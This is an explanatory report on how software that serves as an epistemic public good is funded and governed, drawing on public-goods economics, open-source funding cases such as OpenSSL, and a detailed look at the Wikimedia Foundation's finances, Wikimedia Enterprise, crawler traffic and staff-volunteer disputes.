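# The Sustainability of Software That Serves as an Epistemic Public Good

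## What are epistemic public goods, and why is their software hard to keep going?

Epistemic public goods are free resources, open to anyone, that help people find out what is true or what other people think. Examples include free encyclopedias, published forecasts and fact checks. Many now depend on software that volunteers, nonprofits or companies keep running. Wikipedia, an encyclopedia that its readers can edit, is the largest. Polis is an open-source program that large groups use to map where they agree and disagree. Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. Public forecasting platforms collect probability estimates of future events, and fact-checking organisations share tools for finding and checking claims.

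The benefit can be very large. The Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) cites an economists' estimate that English Wikipedia gives people in the United States about $42 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value they get from it beyond what they pay. That value doesn't produce income by itself. Someone still has to pay for servers, fix the software and recruit volunteers, and most of the people who benefit have little personal reason to do any of it.

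### Which parts of such a tool are public goods

Economists define a public good as one that is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can practically keep out people who do not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry traces the first property to Paul Samuelson's work in 1954 and the second to Richard Musgrave's in 1959. Goods with neither property, such as food, are private goods. A cinema is a club good because the owner can turn people away but one viewer hardly affects another. Fish stocks are a common-pool resource because they are hard to fence off and every catch leaves fewer fish.

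A tool like Wikipedia has several parts, and they fall in different places on this grid.

| Part | Does use leave less for others? | Can someone shut people out? | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code under an open licence | No | Not from versions already released | Public good |
| Published content under an open licence | No | Not from copies already released | Public good |
| Hosted service | Yes, when traffic nears capacity | Yes, with a login, a fee or a shutdown | Club good, or a common-pool resource if the operator admits everyone |
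| Public trust in the results | Relying on it, no; abusing it, yes | Hardly | Public good that misuse wears down |

The hosted service is the most vulnerable part of the software. A million people querying one server can bring it down, even though they could each hold a copy of the program without interfering with one another. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, listed mainframe computers and the internet, along with irrigation systems, among the facilities that people build for joint use and can congest. The owner can also close the service overnight, and it is the only part most users ever use.

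Trust is harder to classify. Readers cannot check every article or forecast, so they rely on a tool's record, and any number of them can do so at once. But a small group that slips falsehoods into an encyclopedia depletes trust that thousands of other people built. The Community Data Science Collective's *New Research Brief* lists several threats Wikipedia has faced, including vandalism, partisan attacks on its credibility, and the capture of some language editions by small groups of ideologically motivated editors. Attacks on Wikipedia's credibility can damage trust even if they don't remove any articles.

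A good can also move from one category in the table to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that radio broadcasts were a public good until technology let broadcasters shut out listeners who had not paid. For software, the law matters at least as much as technology. *Digital Commons as Providers of Public Digital Infrastructures* (Krewer and Warso, 2024) describes digital public goods as resources that people design, technically and legally, so that nobody's use crowds out or excludes anyone else's. A program is a public good because its owner has used a licence to give up the power to exclude others.

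### Licences, copyleft and forks

By default, copyright gives only a program's author the right to copy and change it. An open-source licence lets everyone copy, change, study and share the code. The standard definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, also bars a licence from discriminating against any person, group or field of endeavour. A charity that releases a tool on these terms therefore cannot stop a wealthy company from using it, or make the company pay.

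Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, require little beyond keeping the copyright notice, so a company may build the code into a closed product. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to release it on the same free terms. Under an ordinary copyleft licence, a company that runs a changed version as a web service on its own servers doesn't have to release it, because it isn't distributing the software. The AGPL, a stricter copyleft licence, extends the requirement to changed versions that people use over a network.

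Some developers make money from that duty by releasing code under the AGPL and selling a more permissive licence to companies that would rather keep their changes private. This can suit a developer who owns all the code, but it is a poor fit for a programming language, because charging would drive away the users who make the language worth learning.

An open licence also permits a fork, a copy that other people develop separately. Forking is users' main protection against a bad owner. In *Roads and Bridges*, a study of open-source infrastructure sponsored by the Ford Foundation, Nadia Eghbal (2016) describes how this worked for Node.js, a widely used tool for running web software. Contributors felt that Joyent, the company in charge, could not represent the whole community. Joyent set up an advisory board, but in 2014 the contributors forked the project as io.js. The following year both communities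 voted to reunite under a new foundation, outside Joyent's control.

That fork succeeded because enough of the developers moved with it. A fork copies the code, and sometimes the content, but not the domain name, the servers, the readers' habits or the reputation. Those may be most of what matters for a tool whose value lies in the number of people taking part. Losing control of such assets can hurt a project even if its licence stays open, as happened with Express.js, another web framework in Eghbal's account. Its author handed the code repository and the domain name to a company called StrongLoop. The community got less support than it expected, and outsiders found it hard to contribute because only StrongLoop had administrative access. One unaffiliated volunteer was left handling the workload.

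### Why large groups pay too little

Suppose a tool costs $500,000 a year to run, and a million users each get $2 of benefit from it. The total benefit is $2 million, four times the cost, so the group is better off with the tool. If every user were asked for $1, the cost would be covered as long as half of them paid.

One user's dollar decides whether the tool survives only if exactly 499,999 others give. If more give, the tool survives without her dollar, and if fewer give, it closes anyway. Even if each of the others tosses a fair coin, the assumption that makes her dollar most likely to matter, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,250. Her expected return on the dollar is then $2 ÷ 1,250, or 0.16 cents. If the others each give with a probability of 40 per cent instead, the chance is practically zero. She does better to keep the dollar and use the tool anyway. This is free riding, which means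 using a good without contributing to its cost because it will be there, or not, whatever one does. Every other user faces the same calculation, and if all of them act on it, the tool closes.

In the coin-toss case, her dollar has an expected value of about $1,600 to all users combined. She therefore has a good reason to give if she cares about the other users, but no reason if she counts only her own benefit.

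The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even if all of them are rational and agree on the goal. Writers on politics had long assumed that they would, much as a single person pursues a private interest. Olson reasoned that in a large organisation, losing one member's dues does not noticeably increase anyone else's burden, so no member can expect their own decision to leave or stay to affect whether others stay. His test case was the state. Governments can call on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, yet every major state in modern history has had to rely on taxes rather than voluntary contributions.

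Olson saw two ways for groups that cannot tax to provide a public good. The first is to be small. Olson noted in the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) that a member who acts alone receives a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten, but a millionth in a group of a million. Two large companies in an industry can bargain over who pays, but a million readers cannot. The second is a selective incentive, which rewards or penalizes individuals according to whether they helped, as when professional associations offer their members journals and insurance. Later designers have tried to change the return on each contribution with schemes such as quadratic funding, which tops up small gifts by a formula.

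Unequal groups behave differently. If one user of the $500,000 tool were a company that gained $5 million a year from it, the company would benefit from paying the whole bill alone, and the other users would have no reason to contribute. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Open software often survives this way, but the tool then depends on one company continuing to find it worthwhile.

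Wikipedia seems hard to explain with Olson's theory. More than a hundred million people have edited it, by the Citizens and Technology Lab's count, and small donations from readers are the main income of the foundation that hosts it. But Olson concedes in a footnote to his 1965 book that the theory is "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic and religious groups, whose members want more than their own material gain. Some of what keeps volunteers going also resembles a selective incentive, such as thanks, which only people who contribute receive. In a randomised trial, the Lab arranged for volunteers to thank more than 2,700 Wikipedia editors, and in preliminary results the editors who received thanks stayed active longer and spent more time editing.

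### How communities sustain shared resources

People who use a shared resource can sometimes look after it themselves, although Olson's argument and the biologist Garrett Hardin's similar one about overgrazed pastures led many economists to think that only governments or private owners could. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues gathered hundreds of case studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and coded those with enough detail to compare. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems.

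No single rule explained the successes, but the lasting systems shared some general features. It was clear who belonged, and the people who lived under the rules could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties began small and grew with repeated offences, and there was a quick, cheap way to settle disputes. Laboratory experiments were consistent with this. Strangers who could not communicate overused a common pool, and letting them talk was enough to reduce the damage.

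Hess and Ostrom attributed part of the older pessimism to confusing commons with open-access resources. Hardin's pasture had no owner or rules and was open to all, whereas most real commons belong to a defined group that can exclude outsiders. They also recognized that Olson's free-rider problem applies to governance. Making and enforcing rules are themselves public goods, since members benefit whether or not they help. A community that governs itself has therefore overcome the free-rider problem in maintaining the shared resource, in making rules, and in enforcing them.

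Wikipedia's self-government resembles these systems in some ways. Editors argue over an article on its discussion page, and experienced volunteers can lock pages and ban people. In 2023, editors of the Ukrainian edition disagreed over whether to call the former president Petro Poroshenko an oligarch. According to the Citizens and Technology Lab, they settled the dispute by presenting statements from the press, scholars and Poroshenko side by side with opinion poll results. The article has kept that format since.

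How far Ostrom's findings apply to digital goods is less certain. Sustaining Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* notes that the research dealt with limited physical resources, and that nobody knows how well the principles apply where reuse has no limit. Pollock's *The Knowledge Commons is Different* argues that physical and knowledge commons differ fundamentally. Reading an encyclopedia article does not use it up. The usual danger is that too few people write and maintain it, so rules about who may change what matter more than rules about who may take how much. Ostrom's evidence is therefore most useful for understanding how people come to cooperate and whom they let govern them, and much less useful for working out who pays for the servers.

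### Four needs

These tools need at least four kinds of contribution, which Olson's theory does not distinguish. A surplus of one kind often does nothing to relieve a shortage of another.

These projects need money for servers, staff and legal costs. They also need maintenance, which means continuing to fix, secure and update the software after it is built. They need contributors to write the articles, rate the notes, cast the votes or make the forecasts, because without them even a well-funded and well-maintained program has nothing to show. Finally, they need an acceptable arrangement for who owns the domain name and the servers, who approves changes, and who could shut the project down.

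Even a project with many contributors may neglect the work that would help most, because volunteers pick their own tasks and may not enjoy the ones that matter to readers. *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods* (2025) cites an earlier finding that over 40 per cent of page views on English Wikipedia went to articles of lower quality than expected from their popularity. The same mismatch appears in software, where writing a new feature is usually more fun than fixing someone else's old bug.

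Money can also create problems of control. When a company hires a project's only maintainer, that person tends to work first on what the employer needs. The company can also stop funding the work. Engine Yard, a software company, employed the maintainers of several tools for the programming language Ruby. Eghbal writes that when it cut back for business reasons, the projects lost their full-time maintainers at nearly the same time.

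### Why building attracts money and upkeep does not

*Roads and Bridges* was the first full account of this problem for open-source software. Its central case is OpenSSL, a free encryption program that two-thirds of web servers used by 2014 to protect passwords and card numbers. One person worked on it full time. The foundation behind it never received more than $2,000 a year in donations and relied on consulting contracts.

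In April 2014 engineers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw introduced in a 2011 update to OpenSSL that could expose the data passing through a server. After the publicity, about 200 donors gave the project roughly $9,000 in total. Companies then gave larger sums, which brought the total to enough to pay four people for three years. The Linux Foundation, a trade association, gathered pledges of nearly $4 million from thirteen companies for security-related projects. OpenSSL had needed the money just as much in 2013, but hardly anyone outside the field knew.

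Another appeal from the same period succeeded. Andrew Godwin, a developer of the web framework Django, asked the public to pay for specific database work. He reached his target in under four hours and eventually raised £17,952 from 507 backers. Yet he doubted that crowdfunding suited open source in general, because it brings a single payment and "requires something you can entirely bound and describe up front." Maintenance is open-ended and hard to describe. When it goes well, nothing happens, so donors have no launch or other obvious sign that their money has achieved its purpose. Maintenance also has to be paid for every year. Monthly tipping might have met that recurring cost, but the average project on Gratipay, one of the main tipping services at the time, received less than $40 a month.

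In the United States, more than half of public spending on transport and water systems goes to maintenance, because taxpayers fund those systems whether or not anyone finds the work exciting. Eghbal argued that open-source software had become important in much the same way as roads and bridges but had nothing like a public works budget.

Some of that has changed since 2016. Sponsorship services such as GitHub Sponsors have made regular giving easier, although *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) reports that in earlier research donations did not consistently lead to more development. Companies and public bodies increasingly use records of which programs rely on which others to choose what to fund, which helps them notice projects that might otherwise be overlooked, as OpenSSL was. Governments have also begun to fund software directly.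 Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund is the best-known case, and researchers have tried to measure the effects of its funding.

*Measuring the Invisible* (2026) used a quasi-experimental design, which tries to isolate the effect of funding that was not randomly assigned, and found mixed results. Funded projects had more code changes, proposed changes, accepted changes and newly reported issues. The study found no evidence that they cleared old backlogs faster, published more releases or gained contributors. These counts may miss some of the most valuable maintenance, such as a security review that finds little. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if funding pays for work but doesn't recruit people who will continue it after the money runs out.

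The basic difficulty Eghbal described remains. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), the report of a workshop of academics and industry professionals, lists among its urgent open questions how to fund long-term maintenance whose effects are diffuse and hard to measure. Krewer and Warso, whose case studies include several projects with government backing, also found communities struggling to secure long-term funding.

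### A test of survival

Tools of this kind can decline for years without closing, so "still online" is a poor measure of survival. A better test has five parts:

1. The service runs. People can reach it and use it without long outages.
2. The code is maintained. Somebody fixes faults and security holes and keeps up with changes in the software it relies on.
3. People still contribute, in numbers and variety sufficient for the results to mean something.
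4. The results stay open. Anyone may read and reuse them without paying or asking permission.
5. No single party can end it. No one company, funder or individual could close the tool, or make it useless, by a decision of its own.

The first four can be judged from how a tool is doing now. The fifth is about what could happen, and a tool may fail it for a decade with no visible harm. An open licence helps because others can restart from the code, but only if they can also replace the servers, the money and the people. Under StrongLoop, Express.js still worked and was free to use, but it had one overstretched volunteer maintaining it, a shrinking number of contributors and a single company in control. The project eventually moved to the Node.js Foundation, which ended that company's control. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL would have passed on openness and failed on maintenance, while two-thirds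 of the web relied on it.

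## Where does Wikipedia's money come from, and how secure is it?

Readers' donations pay most of the cost of running Wikipedia. The money goes to the Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit that owns the domain name, the trademark and the servers, and employs the engineers. Volunteers write the articles. Wikipedia began in 2001 with funding from Bomis, a for-profit company belonging to its co-founder Jimmy Wales, and the early community broadly opposed advertising. Wales set up the Foundation in 2003. Server failures that year led to the first fundraising drive, and the Foundation ended its first financial year with about $57,000.

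In the year to June 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation took in $207.5 million and spent $208.5 million. The deficit is unusual, though too small to be an emergency. The Foundation's revenue had exceeded its spending in every year from 2003–04 to 2023–24, and Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe (2025) reported record revenue for 2024–25 in *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*.

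### Who gives

Gifts make up roughly nine-tenths of the Foundation's revenue. Most are small and come from people who saw a banner on Wikipedia or received an email. Millions of people give this way, even though they could use Wikipedia without giving.

Large donors matter much less than they once did. In 2008 the Sloan Foundation, a charitable foundation that supports science, promised $3 million over three years to an organisation whose entire revenue in 2007–08 was $5 million. Wikipedia could hardly have ignored a funder of that size. But all the donors who gave $500,000 or more between 2008 and 2019 contributed about $29 million between them, which was only around 4 per cent of the Foundation's revenue over roughly the same years. (Gifts to its separate endowment are extra.)

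This protects Wikipedia from the kind of shock that hit the Ruby projects when Engine Yard stopped paying their maintainers. No donor is big enough to close the site by leaving. But the Foundation finds most of its small donors through Wikipedia itself. If page views keep falling, fewer people will see the banners, and income could drop even if readers are as generous as ever.

The Foundation also earns money from investments and from Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid data service. Investment income is small and unreliable. The Wikimedia Foundation (2023) reported an investment loss in 2021–22, when total revenue fell from $163 million to $155 million, and a modest gain the following year, when revenue rose to $180 million.

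### What the money buys

Most of the money pays people. The Wikimedia Foundation's audited statements for the year to June 2024 break down roughly as follows.

| Spending in 2023–24 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $106 million | 59% |
| Grants | $27 million | 15% |
| Internet hosting | $3 million | 2% |
| Everything else, including professional services, payment processing and travel | $42 million | 24% |
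| Total | $178 million | 100% |

The grants go mainly to the national chapters and other groups that support volunteers. They have also usually included $5 million a year for the endowment. That money is saved, so the total slightly overstates what the Foundation has spent on current activities.

Critics focus on how little of the Foundation's spending goes to hosting. Hosting costs rose to about $3.5 million in 2024–25 but were still less than 2 per cent of spending, and readers who give to keep Wikipedia online may be surprised that nearly all of their money goes elsewhere. The complaint returned in December 2026 after the Foundation showed British readers an appeal citing rising hardware costs. International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) describes social media users questioning why an organisation with so much money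 needed more.

The hosting figure is accurate, but it is a poor measure of the cost of running the site. It excludes the servers, which the Foundation owns and keeps in rented space in commercial data centres. It also excludes the engineers, who are a much larger expense. Some of their work is the invisible maintenance that Eghbal found donors reluctant to fund. In 2025, for example, they removed the separate web addresses that Wikipedia had used for mobile phones since 2008. Google had changed how it indexed such sites, so readers arriving from its search results were being sent through an extra redirect. Oltrepier and colleagues reported that removing the redirect cut mobile response times by 20 per cent.

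The same project also supports some criticism of the Foundation. The engineers discovered that Google knew of only half of the 140 million pages on Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's library of free images and other media, and that the number it listed had probably been shrinking for two years. The Foundation had about 650 staff and contractors but had missed the problem. Its spending grew from $69 million in 2016–17 to $178 million in 2023–24, and critics can reasonably ask whether maintenance improved in proportion. The financial statements can't settle that question, but they do show that any deep cut would fall mostly on staff, who were already in dispute with the Foundation in 2026.

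### How long the reserves would last

One common measure of a charity's cushion is its net assets, meaning everything it owns minus everything it owes, divided by its monthly spending.

| Year to June | Spending | Net assets | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.5 million | $5.2 million | 18 |
| 2014 | $45.9 million | $53.5 million | 14 |
| 2019 | $91.4 million | $165.6 million | 22 |
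| 2021 | $111.8 million | $231.2 million | 25 |
| 2024 | $178.5 million | $271.6 million | 18 |

Wikipedia's savings have grown almost continuously, which is what people notice when they see a donation banner. But the length of time those savings could cover its spending peaked in 2021 and had fallen by about a quarter by 2024, because spending grew faster than savings.

The $328 million in assets reported in British headlines would cover about 19 months of spending at the 2025–26 rate. That probably overstates what the Foundation could use in a crisis, because assets can include equipment, unpaid pledges and money that donors have reserved for particular purposes. A stricter measure is the $213 million that the Foundation held in shares, bonds and similar investments in June 2025, which would last about 12 months.

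Both estimates assume that income stops completely, which is hard to imagine while the site is still up. A gradual decline is more likely. If gifts fell by a fifth and stayed there while spending didn't change, the Foundation would be short by about $38 million a year, and its investments could cover the gap for about five and a half years even if they earned nothing. That is enough time to cut costs or find other income, and very few open-source projects would have nearly as long.

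Some critics argue that the Foundation could live off its investments for good. At a return of 5 per cent, $213 million would earn a little under $11 million a year. After $3.5 million for hosting, the rest would pay for about 45 people at the Foundation's average cost per employee. They might well keep the encyclopedia online for some time, but they would also have to handle security, legal threats, software updates and replacement servers for one of the most visited websites in the world, with no money left for grants. The critics are right that Wikipedia would not vanish next month if a reader declined to give, but it still needs donations.

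The Foundation's savings protect it against a bad year, but they also make its next appeal for donations less convincing, and such appeals bring in most of its income. Urgently worded banners make the savings look worse to people who find out about them.

### What the Endowment could pay for

The Wikimedia Endowment is a second pool of money, intended to last indefinitely. An endowment invests its principal and spends only some of the returns. The Foundation announced this one in January 2016, with a target of $100 million in ten years, and reached it in five. The Tides Foundation, a charity that manages funds for other donors, held the money at first. Since September 2023 the Endowment has been a separate charity with its own board and accounts.

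The Wikimedia Endowment held $144.3 million at the end of 2023–24 (Lappen, 2024, *Wikimedia Foundation and Wikimedia Endowment audit reports*) and $169.4 million a year later. The $25 million increase includes new gifts as well as investment returns, so it is not the endowment's yearly yield.

Endowments meant to keep up with inflation often spend 4 or 5 per cent of their value each year. At those rates, the Wikimedia Endowment would provide between $6.8 million and $8.5 million a year. That is about twice the hosting bill, but it would cover only 12 to 15 days of the Foundation's total spending. To pay for the whole budget, the Endowment would need between $4.2 billion and $5.2 billion, or 25 to 31 times what it has.

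The Endowment is better understood as insurance for a small core of work. Even if donations collapsed, its returns could pay for the data centres and perhaps 20 or 30 engineers each year without drawing on the principal. Keeping the money in a separate charity adds some protection, because the Foundation's trustees cannot simply spend it in a bad year. But the two organisations are still linked. The Foundation has regularly donated to the Endowment, the Endowment pays the Foundation for staff time ($1.8 million in 2022–23), and Nataliia Tymkiv, who had chaired the Foundation's board, joined the Endowment's board in March 2026.

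### How Wikimedia Enterprise charges for free content

Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Foundation launched in October 2021, sells a fast, dependable connection to the Foundation's servers for content that is already free to everyone. The Foundation can decide who gets that service, even though it cannot restrict access to the text itself.

Imagine a search company that wants to show facts from Wikipedia beside its results. It can copy the pages, or use the Foundation's free interfaces for programs, known as APIs, which limit how many requests each user can make. It would then have to turn pages designed for human readers into consistent data, and keep checking for changes. If it would rather pay, the arrangement works like this:

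1. The company signs a contract with a subsidiary of the Foundation.
2. It chooses how to receive the data. It can request particular articles, download a snapshot of a large body of content, or take a continuous stream of changes as editors make them.
3. Enterprise supplies the data in a structured form that programs can use easily, at volumes above the free limits and with high reliability.
4. The company pays according to how much it uses.
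5. The text arrives under the same open licence as before. The company gets no exclusive rights, and its competitors can still copy every article.

Google was the first paying customer, in 2022. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, gets the service free.

For most of its short life, Enterprise was an experiment that depended on other income. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise Financial Report*, published on its Diff blog in November 2025, gives revenue of $8.3 million and expenses of $4.4 million for 2024–25. Revenue rose 148 per cent from the year before, which implies an earlier figure of about $3.3 million. This was Enterprise's first full year of profit, and by then it had earned back the Foundation's initial investment. The $3.9 million surplus slightly exceeded the year's hosting bill.

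Wikimedia Enterprise still brought in only about 4 per cent of the Foundation's revenue. It had 13 commercial customers, who paid an average of about $640,000 each, though the individual amounts probably vary a great deal. It names several of the smaller customers, including the search engine Ecosia and Pleias, a company that trains AI models on open data.

In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the Foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, but did not disclose the prices. Donations brought in more than twenty times as much as Enterprise in 2024–25, although the news report *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* lists the two together as the Foundation's chief source of revenue. Another year of 148 per cent growth would take Enterprise to about $20 million, or a tenth of the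 Foundation's revenue, but growth that comes from a few large contracts may not repeat.

### What automated downloads cost

The Foundation's practical argument for charging is that AI companies' crawlers put a heavy load on its servers. These programs, also called scrapers, go through a website and copy what they find, often to train AI models.

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting openly licensed images for AI models. Wikimedia Commons, which has 144 million files, is an obvious source of such images.

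Automated visits are also more expensive than human ones. People tend to want the same popular pages at the same time, so the Foundation keeps copies of those pages in data centres near readers around the world. Crawlers request everything, including articles that nobody has opened for months. Those articles usually have no nearby copy, so the request goes to one of the main data centres, which does more work to answer it. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides for internet engineers, bots accounted for 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. If those shares are comparable, an automated page view was between three and four times as likely as a human one to be expensive. The figures cover bots of every kind, so AI companies are responsible for only part of this traffic.

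The extra load also leaves less room for sudden surges of readers. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his article received more than 2.8 million views in a day, and many people also played a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and some pages loaded slowly for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues used the episode to explain why rising everyday bot traffic worried them. A newer problem is AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and can send requests in bulk. In October 2026 the Foundation blamed a major May outage at Wikidata, its free database of facts, on thousands of queries from OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it would work with the Foundation to investigate.

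These figures show that crawlers are a nuisance, but not that they are a large expense. Hosting costs rose by only about $0.4 million between 2023–24 and 2024–25, while downloads were growing quickly. Even if bots accounted for 65 per cent of the hosting bill, they would have cost about $2.3 million, or around 1 per cent of the Foundation's spending. New servers would add to that. Engineers' time is probably the larger cost, since the slides also mention constant disruption and a high workload for the infrastructure teams, but the Foundation has not estimated how much it comes to.

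So recovering costs is only a modest part of the case for Enterprise. A better argument is that some of the richest companies in the world benefit greatly from Wikipedia and can afford to help support it. Olson thought large beneficiaries like these might pay even when others don't, and Enterprise gives them something in return, so they can justify the payment to their shareholders.

Payment is still voluntary in that a company that dislikes the price can go back to copying pages, which limits what the Foundation can charge. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation has begun to slow down some scrapers to discourage the heaviest users.

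### Could AI companies buy influence?

One worry about Enterprise is that a nonprofit that depends on a few AI companies might avoid criticising them, put their technical requests ahead of readers' needs, or go easy on them in arguments about copyright.

Enterprise supplies only 4 per cent of the Foundation's revenue, so the Foundation does not depend on it much yet. If all 13 customers had left in 2024–25, the Foundation would have lost a surplus worth about a week of its current spending. Even a customer that supplied half of Enterprise's income would have accounted for only 2 per cent of total revenue. Customers' contracts also give them no direct way to alter articles, because volunteers write and edit the content. And because the text is openly licensed, a company cannot pay to keep it from rivals, which is the usual attraction of such a deal.

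That could change with growth. The Foundation would be reluctant to offend a customer that supplied a tenth of its revenue, particularly if donations were falling. Outsiders cannot easily watch for such dependence while prices and individual customers' shares of revenue are secret. The Foundation could help by publishing the largest customer's share each year, which would not require it to reveal any contract.

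Google has more influence over Wikipedia than any other company, and may have gained it without paying. According to the Foundation's account of its mobile addresses, Google referred about 60 per cent of page views, and when Google changed how it indexed websites, the Foundation had to rebuild part of its site. Google is also a donor and an Enterprise customer, but its payments are small compared with the income that depends on readers finding Wikipedia through its search engine. Refusing the payments would not reduce Wikipedia's dependence on Google for readers.

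### Is the Foundation selling volunteers' work?

The other main objection, from the volunteers' side, is that editors gave their time to a free encyclopedia, and the Foundation now earns millions by delivering their work to some of the largest companies in the world.

In legal terms, the Foundation sells Enterprise customers a service that paid staff built and run, not the articles. Editors publish their text under a Creative Commons copyleft licence, which allows commercial reuse as long as the user gives credit. Companies were making money from Wikipedia long before Enterprise existed, and they would continue if it closed. The difference for volunteers is that some of the profit now goes to the organisation that hosts their work.

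A fast feed of Wikipedia is valuable only because people keep the articles accurate and up to date. An editor can accept that the licence lets anyone reuse her work and still dislike the Foundation acting as the supplier. Volunteers might also feel less inclined to correct an article without pay if they come to see it as a product. Sharing the money is unlikely to solve this, since the surplus for 2024–25 comes to about $14 for each of the roughly 277,000 volunteers the Foundation counted in 2024. They would probably care more about having a say in how the Foundation spends it.

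The licence also sets no minimum quality for the free service. The Foundation could comply with it and still let the free interfaces become slow, restrictive or out of date, which would make the paid service more attractive. Slowing down abusive scrapers is reasonable, and so far the money at stake gives the Foundation little reason to go further. But a researcher or small nonprofit that needs data in bulk could lose practical access to Wikipedia even if every article remained legally free, so the limits on free access deserve as much attention as Enterprise's revenue.

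## Who controls Wikipedia's software, and what happens when staff and volunteers object?

Volunteers decide what goes into Wikipedia, while the Wikimedia Foundation makes almost all the decisions about its software and machines. Each language edition's editors write its articles and make its rules. In March 2026, for instance, English Wikipedia's editors prohibited text generated by AI language models, according to The Wikipedian's *Paris Syndrome* (2026), a blogger's report on that year's Wikimania conference. The Foundation sets the budget and employs most of the engineers who maintain MediaWiki, the open-source program that runs the site.

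Each side has some ways to resist the other.

| What | Who decides | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and editorial rules | Volunteers | The Foundation can ban users, or remove text for legal reasons |
| Scripts that change how an edition looks and works | Trusted volunteers | The Foundation can overrule them |
| MediaWiki and its extensions | Mostly the Foundation's engineers | Volunteers can contribute code, or hide unwanted features with scripts |
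| Servers, domain name and trademarks | The Foundation | Volunteers can copy the content to another site |
| Budget and staffing | The chief executive and the board | Volunteers vote on some board seats, and since September 2026 US staff can bargain over working conditions |

In 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation and volunteers clashed over Media Viewer, a new feature that opened images in a full-screen display. Some volunteer administrators tried to use site scripts to disable it for readers. The Foundation responded with Superprotect, a setting that let only its own staff edit the pages containing those scripts. This stopped the administrators' changes, but volunteers were so angry that the Foundation removed Superprotect in 2015.

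### Who chooses the board

The Foundation has no voting members. Its board of trustees hires the chief executive and oversees the budget. Volunteers and affiliates, such as the national chapters, vote on some seats, and the board chooses who fills others. The bylaws also let the board give Jimmy Wales a founder's seat. Trustees may serve at most three consecutive full terms, or nine years. The board was down to ten members in August 2026, according to *Union process progresses, unanswered questions about Littler Mendelson remain* (Kolbe and HaeB, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost.

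The board also has a large say in who may stand. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) announced a two-week vote that October to fill two of the community-and-affiliate seats. The Signpost (2025) counted six candidates on the shortlist, but two never reached the ballot because the board's governance committee recommended removing them. In July 2026 the board proposed stricter rules. Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026) explained in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* that a candidate would need two years' recent experience in a role such as arbitrator, steward or affiliate board member, which would exclude ordinary editors who held no such office. After two weeks of criticism, a trustee conceded that the proposal needed more work.

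### How the Wishlist turned requests into software

The Community Wishlist gave volunteers more direct influence on the software. The Foundation started it in 2015, just after the Superprotect fight, and copied the idea from Wikimedia Germany. Once a year, editors spent two weeks proposing improvements. Staff merged duplicates and removed out-of-scope requests, and editors voted on the rest. A small group of engineers called Community Tech spent the next year working on the ten most popular.

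*Community Tech team is disbanded, controversy erupts* (Mitchsavl, Datta and HaeB, 2026) credits the first vote with a bot that repairs dead links by pointing them to copies in the Internet Archive, and with CopyPatrol, which alerts editors to possible copyright violations. *Putting the Wish into the Wishlist* (Barkeep49, 2026), a volunteer's critique of the Foundation, argues that the vote also changed the Foundation's priorities. The Foundation had repeatedly declined to plan for a dark mode or for repairs to the toolbar that volunteers use to check new articles, and did both only after editors voted for them. Donors and volunteer programmers both tend to neglect dull, necessary work such as tools for checking new pages, so it was valuable to have a team of paid engineers taking orders from the people who used the tools.

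Under this system, English Wikipedia's editors outvoted those of smaller projects, and some winning wishes were too big for one small team. In 2021 the team stopped promising to address the top ten wishes and began weighing effort and impact as well as votes. Editors complained that popular wishes went unfulfilled, and by 2023 some wanted to scrap the system.

In 2024 the Foundation redesigned the Wishlist to get other engineering teams to share the work. The Wishlist would stay open all year, and editors would vote on "focus areas", bundles of related wishes that staff put together, instead of single wishes. Participation fell from 1,439 editors in 2023 to 439 under the new system. The most popular wish in 2023 had received 240 votes, while no focus area got more than 43. Other teams helped with only 21 wishes, and Mitchsavl and colleagues found just seven that a team had taken on by itself,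 most of them small bug fixes.

### The dispute of 2026

Staff had twice tried and failed to form a union before 2026. On 6 February, about two weeks after Bernadette Meehan became chief executive, the engineer Bryan Davis announced a third attempt, Wiki Workers United. Its demands included consistent hiring and layoff practices and a role for employees in annual planning, according to heise online's *Unionization at Wikimedia* (2026).

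On 13 May the Foundation dismissed Brooke Vibber, its first employee and MediaWiki's lead developer for more than twenty years. A week later it announced that it would disband Community Tech, a team of five engineers and a manager. The six had about two weeks to find other jobs at the Foundation. Three did, and the other three left on 5 June.

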